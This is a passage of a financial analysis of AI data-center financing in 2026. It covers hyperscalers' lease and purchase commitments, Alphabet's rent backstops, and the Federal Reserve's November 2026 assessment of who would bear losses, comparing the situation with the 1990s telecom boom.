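Amazon reported that it had agreed to buy $159.6 billion of property and equipment, and another $94.8 billion of energy, digital content and software. Microsoft's quarterly filing did not include a total.

Suppose a company agrees to buy between 100,000 and 200,000 chips at $10,000 each and has $500 million of routine orders that it can cancel. It would report $2.5 billion under Alphabet's method and $1 billion under Meta's or Amazon's. Under Microsoft's, it would report nothing until its annual report.

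Alphabet was still using minimum amounts in June. Its total rose by $113.4 billion between June and September, and the new method could account for some of the increase. But the increase is lower than the value of the new contracts, because Alphabet took delivery of goods it had ordered earlier. It spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment during the quarter.

### Nikkei's total on current figures

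The filings allow a rough update of Nikkei's total. Keeping Leung's purchase figures for Microsoft and Oracle, which have no newer equivalent in the quarterly data, and replacing everything else gives:

| Billions of dollars | Uncommenced leases | Purchase commitments | Total | Nikkei's total in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 130.5 | 924.4 | 1,054.9 | 408.0 |
| Meta | 355.7 | 454.5 | 810.3 | 420.6 |
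| Amazon | 164.9 | 254.4 | 419.3 | 210 |
| Microsoft and Oracle | 653 | 155 (old figures) | 808 | 612 |
| **All five** | **1,304** | **1,788** | **3,092** | **1,651** |

The total is about $3.1 trillion, or 1.9 times Nikkei's figure. Without the old figures for Microsoft and Oracle, it would still be $2.9 trillion. Most of the July data was from March, so the commitments nearly doubled in about six months, faster than the average pace of the previous four years.

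The $3.1 trillion figure is approximate. Alphabet's use of maximum amounts raises it, and Microsoft's old purchase figure probably lowers it. The total could also still count some data centers twice, because Meta has contracts to rent computers from other hyperscalers. But the five companies had now reached the total that Morgan Stanley had counted for seven companies in August.

Purchases made up 58% of the new total, up from half in July. This makes "hidden debt" a slightly worse description than it was, because an order for chips is less like debt than a 15-year lease is.

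Alphabet accounted for 45% of the increase. In March its commitments were smaller than its $462 billion revenue backlog. By September they were almost twice its backlog, which had grown to $567.7 billion according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the advertising news site PPC Land.

This weakens the argument that customers had already agreed to pay for what the companies were ordering. Alphabet will use much of the equipment for its own products, such as search, and could sign more customers before the equipment arrives. But it has not yet signed them, and some of its orders run until 2032.

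### What falls due in the next year

The payments due soon had also grown, and for two of the companies they were now close to or above a year's operating cash flow. Even $3.1 trillion might be manageable if it were spread over many years.

| Company | Purchase commitments due | Share of a year's operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $213.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 | 126% |
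| Meta | $121.4 billion in 2027 | 94% |
| Amazon (property and equipment only) | $63.9 billion in 2027 | 43% |

Alphabet's cash flow in the table is its rate for the first nine months of 2026. Meta's and Amazon's are the first-quarter figures used earlier, so their shares would be lower if their cash flow has grown since.

In March, Meta owed $47.65 billion on its purchase commitments for 2027, or 37% of a year's operating cash flow. By September, the amount for 2027 was two and a half times as large. Meta also owed $45.85 billion in the last three months of 2026, more than the $32.2 billion of cash its business generated in the first quarter.

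To raise part of the money, Meta had started selling $35 billion of shares by late October and planned to sell $60 billion more, according to Second Order by TKN.

Alphabet was in a similar position but had much more cash in reserve. In the third quarter, it spent 121% of its operating cash flow on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Its 2026 spending plan would require another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter.

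Alphabet has $711 billion of purchase commitments due after the next 12 months. It expects to make most of its payments on the long-term supply agreements by the end of 2031. Paying the whole $711 billion by then would take about $167 billion a year, nearly all the cash its business now generates, so Alphabet would need to keep growing, cut other spending or raise more money. It could end up paying less, since the total includes the maximum amounts of some contracts.

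In March, Meta and Alphabet could have met the next year's purchase commitments from operating cash flow with money left over. By September, Meta would have had very little left over, and Alphabet would have needed growth or outside money. These schedules do not mean that the companies are about to run out of money. Amazon's cloud business told investors that it had sold all its capacity into 2028, so at least some of the new equipment has customers waiting for it.

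### Alphabet's backstops

None of these totals includes Alphabet's promises to pay other companies' data-center rent if they default. At the end of September it had signed $48.0 billion of these backstops, according to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. The amount had risen steadily during the year:

| Billions of dollars | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
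|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data-center backstops | 16.9 | 28.4 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Further backstops promised | not available | 33.3 | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Guarantees, mainly for power equipment | 5.7 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 22.8 |

Alphabet's signed backstops rose by $15.4 billion between March and June. Almost all of the increase came from an April agreement to backstop about $15.3 billion for a single data-center provider. The largest increase in the third quarter was in the power guarantees, which tripled.

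The September figures add up to $98.5 billion, matching Rijo's total. Of that, $27.7 billion was for backstops that Alphabet had promised but not yet signed, so $70.8 billion was already in force.

Suppose a young AI company with a backstop from Alphabet rents a building for $200 million a year for 15 years and goes bankrupt after five. Alphabet takes over the remaining $2 billion of rent. If it finds a tenant at $120 million a year, it loses $80 million a year, or $800 million over the remaining ten years. In some agreements it also has to cover the power bill.

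Alphabet can, under certain conditions, end a backstop early by making a payment. Its exposure also falls as tenants pay their rent. The $48.0 billion is therefore the most it could owe, and it will probably pay far less unless many tenants fail at the same time.

That is most likely to happen if demand for AI falls, when Alphabet would also struggle to find new tenants and its own cloud business could suffer. The two risks can be closely connected, as with Crux AI, a computing venture in which Alphabet owns a minority stake alongside Blackstone. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux, and $10.0 billion of the backstops Alphabet has promised are for Crux. If Crux failed after Alphabet signed those backstops, Alphabet could lose a customer and have to pay that customer's rent.

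## Who would bear the losses: the Federal Reserve's assessment, November 2026

On November 13, 2026, the Federal Reserve published its first detailed look at how companies were financing AI data centers, in a section of its twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report* called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". None of the five previous editions had such a section, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

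The Fed covered seven companies, Nikkei's five plus the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, using figures up to the second quarter. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. Morgan Stanley had published a similar total for the same seven companies in August, and by September the total for Nikkei's five alone had passed $3 trillion. The Fed mainly added information about who had lent the money for the buildings and chips, and who could lose it.

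### What the Fed counted

The $2 trillion includes take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Nikkei's total appears to leave out the guarantees, such as Meta's for Hyperion.

The Fed warned that the amounts are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. For example, a company that signs a 15-year lease with $1 billion of total rent, orders $1 billion of chips, and guarantees that a building will be worth $1 billion would add $3 billion to a count like the Fed's. At a 5% discount rate, the lease would become a liability of about $690 million when the leased building opens. The company would pay the full $1 billion for the chips but get to use them, and it might never have to pay anything on the guarantee.

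Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr therefore called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value" in a speech in Milan on November 16, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026).

The seven companies' recorded debt was roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported the debt had already passed that amount by the second quarter, but Barr said it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". Barr's timing fits better with Morgan Stanley's August figure of about $770 billion, which also included leases.

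#### Borrowing for AI in 2026

The Fed also measured borrowing for "advanced computing", a category that includes borrowers outside the seven companies. Borrowing in this category exceeded $680 billion in about the first ten months of 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, so the monthly pace was more than six times as fast.

Companies with good credit ratings did most of this borrowing. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. A pension fund that bought a cross-section of these bonds in 2026 would have put nearly a third of the money into advanced computing, perhaps without intending to.

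The Fed estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of this debt was outstanding in public markets. It could not reliably estimate the total because private lenders disclose less about their deals.

### How a loss could spread

An article on interest.co.nz points out that borrowers must make repayments on a fixed schedule even though AI companies' revenue is uncertain. It cites David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending for the year, roughly $750 billion, would need about $1.5 trillion of revenue from end customers over the life of the equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $300 billion a year to pay for a single year's spending. At their September rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning less than $120 billion a year. Demand could therefore grow quickly and still not bring in enough revenue to pay lenders and landlords.

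The Fed described the links between borrowers and lenders in general terms. A made-up project shows how a shortfall could move along them.

A developer spends $2 billion on a data center and rents it to a young AI company for $200 million a year. The money comes from three places:

- $300 million of equity from the developer and an investment fund
- a $400 million junior loan at 10% interest from a private credit fund
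- a $1.3 billion senior loan at 6% from banks

The senior lenders get their money first if anything goes wrong, so they accept a lower rate. Interest on the two loans comes to $118 million a year, and the rent covers it comfortably.

#### The tenant defaults

Suppose demand for AI disappoints and the tenant runs out of money. If a hyperscaler has backstopped the lease, it takes over the $200 million annual rent, and the developer keeps paying its lenders. The hyperscaler finds a new tenant, but only at $110 million a year because other data centers are also empty. It loses $90 million a year, and nobody else loses anything.

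The Fed meant this sort of support when it wrote that large companies could help weaker borrowers "without having an immediate, direct effect" on their own balance sheets. The large company's accounts would have shown only a small liability before the tenant failed.

Without a backstop, the developer has to find the new tenant itself. The rent of $110 million no longer covers the $118 million of interest. The banks still receive their $78 million, but the private credit fund gets only $32 million of the $40 million it is due. The developer defaults, and the lenders sell the building.

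#### Who loses when the building sells

If buyers want an annual return of 8%, they will pay about $1.375 billion for a building that earns $110 million. The developer and its partner lose their whole $300 million. The banks get back their $1.3 billion, which leaves $75 million for the private credit fund.

The result depends heavily on the price:

| Sale price | Equity investors lose | Private credit fund loses | Banks lose |
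|---|---|---|---|
| $1.7 billion | $300 million | nothing | nothing |
| $1.375 billion | $300 million | $325 million | nothing |
| $1.0 billion | $300 million | $400 million | $300 million |

The banks lose money on their own loan only if the building's price falls more than a third below its cost. But they may also have lent to the private credit fund. If $150 million of the fund's $400 million came from a bank, the fund must repay that bank even though it recovered only $75 million. The fund could probably still do so after one bad loan, because it can use income from its other loans. But if many of those loans also depend on AI, the bank could lose money on the fund in a slump even if it lost nothing on its own building loans.

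Losses could also spread through the wider economy. The Fed noted that AI investment had been an important source of US growth in 2026, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查* (2026). An unexpected fall in companies' profits could push down share prices, reduce investment and make lenders more cautious, so even companies that had never rented a data center might find it harder to borrow.

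### Who has lent the money

Investors who own the equity and the riskier debt are the most exposed to losses. The Fed named high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles. Business development companies are investment funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses, and many sell shares to the public.

Some of these lenders had less room for losses than others. Business development companies' share prices had recently fallen, and investors were taking out more money than they put in, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's findings. Some funds were limiting withdrawals, which keeps them from having to sell loans cheaply. But a fund that is losing investors has little new money to lend, so a developer with a construction loan coming due might need to find another lender.

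Life insurers were also using a lot of borrowed money by historical standards. They can usually hold a bond longer than a fund can, since most customers don't ask for their money back at once, and a 20-year data-center bond suits an insurer that will pay pensions for 20 years. Waiting helps if the bond's price has fallen because other investors are nervous, but not if the tenant has left and no one else wants the building.

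#### Close to $1 trillion at the largest banks

The largest US bank holding companies had "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to the companies paying for the buildout. A bank holding company is the parent of a bank and its related businesses. The figure covers exposure to:

- large technology companies
- data-center developers
- SPVs for AI projects
- private credit vehicles
- utilities involved in financing advanced computing

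The risk of lending to these borrowers varies widely. A loan to Microsoft is about as safe as corporate lending gets, and a bank would get its money back even if several of the company's data centers stood empty. A construction loan to a developer whose only tenant is an AI start-up is much riskier. Utilities probably fall in between. They can often pass costs on to their customers, but a utility that builds a power station for a campus still has to pay for it if the campus never opens.

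Lichtenberg and EconoTimes give only the total, which is less worrying if more of it consists of loans to strong technology companies.

The $1 trillion also leaves out smaller US banks, insurers and investment funds, and probably most foreign banks. The Japanese bank MUFG, for example, helped lead the $38 billion of loans for Oracle's sites in Texas and Wisconsin.

Adding the $3 trillion of commitments to the banks' exposure would count some money twice, because developers will repay many of their bank loans with rent from the technology companies.

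Banks would also get some of their money back after most defaults. A 5% loss on $1 trillion would be $50 billion, a little less than JPMorgan Chase, the largest of the banks, earned in 2024. That would hurt the banks, but it would probably not bring down the banking system by itself. The danger would be greater if losses on AI loans coincided with losses on shares, property and ordinary business loans.

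### When a supplier funds its customer

The financing of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, creates another link between strong companies and weak ones. A smaller company can borrow to buy GPUs and pledge them as collateral. GPU makers often guarantee the chips' future value, which reduces the lender's loss if their price falls. They may also buy shares in the smaller company. The Fed called this combination "circular financing".

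In the $20 billion package for xAI, for example, Nvidia was to invest as much as $2 billion in the SPV that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. About $12.5 billion of the package was debt. If Nvidia invests the full $2 billion and the SPV spends all $20 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $20 billion of sales, a tenth of which it funded itself.

The other $18 billion comes from outside investors, so "circular" describes a fairly small part of this deal. But they may have been more willing to invest because Nvidia had put in its own money.

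Suppose that the SPV repays a fifth of its debt each year and that xAI stops paying rent after three years. The SPV still owes $5 billion, but the chips are old and sell for $3 billion. The lenders lose $2 billion, and Nvidia and the other shareholders lose whatever part of their investment they have not already recovered from the rent.

A guarantee would move more of the loss to Nvidia. If Nvidia had promised that the chips would still be worth $5 billion, it would have to pay the $2 billion shortfall. With its $2 billion of equity also gone, it could lose up to $4 billion on a $20 billion sale. If the chips had cost $6 billion to make, Nvidia would still have made a profit of about $10 billion.

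The arithmetic helps explain why a supplier might accept such a deal. Nvidia's bigger problem would come afterward, because xAI would not be ordering replacements and the SPV's used chips would compete with Nvidia's new ones. If Nvidia had made similar deals with many customers, it could face guarantee payments and falling sales at the same time.

#### Borrowing against chips

Several smaller AI cloud companies already borrow against their GPUs. The newsletter materialtech's *data centers the canary in the ai hype coalmine* names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Fluidstack and Lambda, and describes a "self-reinforcing leverage loop" in which companies use chips they already own to raise money for more data centers.

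The loop can also run backward. If one company fails and its lenders sell 100,000 GPUs, the price of used GPUs falls, which makes another company's collateral worth less. That company's lenders may then refuse to renew its loans, even though it has never missed a payment, and it may have to sell GPUs too. A guarantee from a GPU maker can stop this early, as long as lenders believe the GPU maker can pay.

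The Fed thought these guarantees could lead hyperscalers and GPU makers to absorb losses in a downturn that would otherwise reach banks and funds. But the companies' own losses could then be much larger than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. The guarantees protect the financial system most when the guarantor is rich and has guaranteed little compared with its profits. Alphabet could probably cover the obligations of a few failed tenants without much trouble, while a smaller company with less cash would offer lenders far less protection.

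### Barr's warning about opacity

Barr's talk in Milan was his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. Most of it was about other dangers. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he warned that trading programs might all react the same way, that criminals might use AI to attack banks, and that AI agents moving customers' money quickly could make bank runs worse.

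Barr was concerned that outsiders could not easily see who would bear a loss on AI financing. According to Lichtenberg, Barr said this could deepen a sell-off once investors became nervous.

An investor might own shares in five business development companies, one of which has lent heavily to the landlords of a large AI start-up. If the start-up fails and the investor can't easily tell which lender is exposed, the cautious choice is to sell all five. If enough investors do the same, the four sound lenders lose money and support because of the unsound one. Better disclosure could protect those four, though it would not save the fifth.

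The technology companies' filings only partly show who would bear the losses. An investor in a fund also needs to know which landlords the fund has lent to, what other debts those landlords have, and whether a stronger company has guaranteed the rent. The Fed similarly wrote that the links between technology companies, public bond markets, private lenders and SPVs needed close monitoring.

### A survey of 23 people

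In September and October, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York repeated its survey of people at financial firms about the biggest risks to the financial system. Twenty of the 23 people it asked (87%) named AI, up from 50% in the spring.

That is a striking rise, even in such a small group, but the 20 people named several separate risks. Some mentioned complex AI financing, while others mentioned AI-driven cyberattacks, expensive shares, or doubts about whether the spending would pay off. The rise therefore doesn't show that all 20 were worried about leases and guarantees.

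The other common answers were:

| Risk | Share of the 23 people |
|---|---|
| A broad fall in the prices of shares and other risky assets | 52% |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 48% |
| Cyberattacks | 43% |
| Unsustainable government debt | 43% |

AI was the most common answer, but people thought that cyberattacks and government debt could have the worst consequences.

The Fed's report used information available up to October 28, and the survey was also complete before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12. The answers therefore don't reflect how lenders viewed Nvidia's guarantees after his resignation.

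### Why the Fed still thought banks were sound

The Fed described the banking system as "sound and resilient". Banks' regulatory capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors do, was near a record high. *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of the Fed's May report, had also shown an improvement in a simpler measure of capital, the ratio of banks' tangible equity to their tangible assets.

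Banks still had large paper losses on fixed-rate bonds and loans, which lose value when interest rates rise. A further rise in long-term rates would increase those losses and make it more expensive for developers to refinance their data centers, so it could weaken banks and some of their AI borrowers at the same time.

Each year, the Fed tests whether large banks could survive a hypothetical severe recession. The tests include the banks' exposure to AI financing, which is somewhat reassuring, but a test built around unemployment and house prices might not capture a slump that hit technology companies, developers, utilities and private lenders at once. On the day of Barr's speech, the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that staff had started to model several scenarios for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment.

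Total business debt was slowly falling relative to the size of the economy, but it was still in the top quarter of its historical range. Hedge funds, which trade with borrowed money, had more leverage than at any time since the Fed's data began in 2013. If AI shares fell sharply, some of those funds might have to sell other investments to repay their lenders, and those sales could spread losses to markets that have little to do with data centers.

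### The comparison with the 1990s telecom boom

The Fed compared the data-center boom with the telecom boom that began in the 1990s, when companies raced to build broadband networks. They borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to fill it. Traffic grew too slowly to pay for so much cable, and many of the companies went bankrupt. The Fed thought AI investment could soon exceed investment in the telecom boom.

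The telecom boom also had circular financing. In 1998 the equipment maker Lucent agreed to provide up to $2 billion in financing to Winstar, a young network company that would buy its equipment. When Winstar filed for bankruptcy in 2001, Lucent lost both a customer and money it had lent. A GPU maker could face the same losses today.

The main difference is that the hyperscalers have other income. Cash flow from their large, profitable businesses in advertising, software and cloud computing paid for much of the construction until 2026. A telecom start-up with an empty network had no other income to repay its bonds. Microsoft can still pay its rent from Office subscriptions and ordinary cloud services if its AI revenue falls short.

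This difference matters less for the weaker companies in the chain. OpenAI and many of the small cloud companies that borrow against GPUs have no older business to fall back on. They look more like the telecom start-ups, though a hyperscaler or chipmaker backs some of them. About half of the large cloud companies' backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so even the strongest companies depend partly on customers like these.

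Data centers also age faster than cable. Fiber that telecom companies laid in 1999 could still carry traffic many years later, and new owners bought some of it cheaply and used it. The buildings and power connections at an AI campus may last as long, but the GPUs, usually the largest cost, may be out of date in five years. Lenders who took over a failed AI company's equipment would need to sell or rent it quickly.

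A long period of weak returns could do damage even without a crash. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* argues that the risks from AI investment go beyond overpriced shares and could include lasting changes to the financial system's structure. For instance, if insurers and private funds become the usual lenders for data centers, they will still hold those loans long after share prices have recovered from a fall.

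The hyperscalers' advantage over the telecom companies was already shrinking when the Fed wrote its report. The hyperscalers' borrowing had accelerated in 2026, and Alphabet and Meta were also selling new shares. Buyers of those shares take on some of the risk that lenders would otherwise bear.
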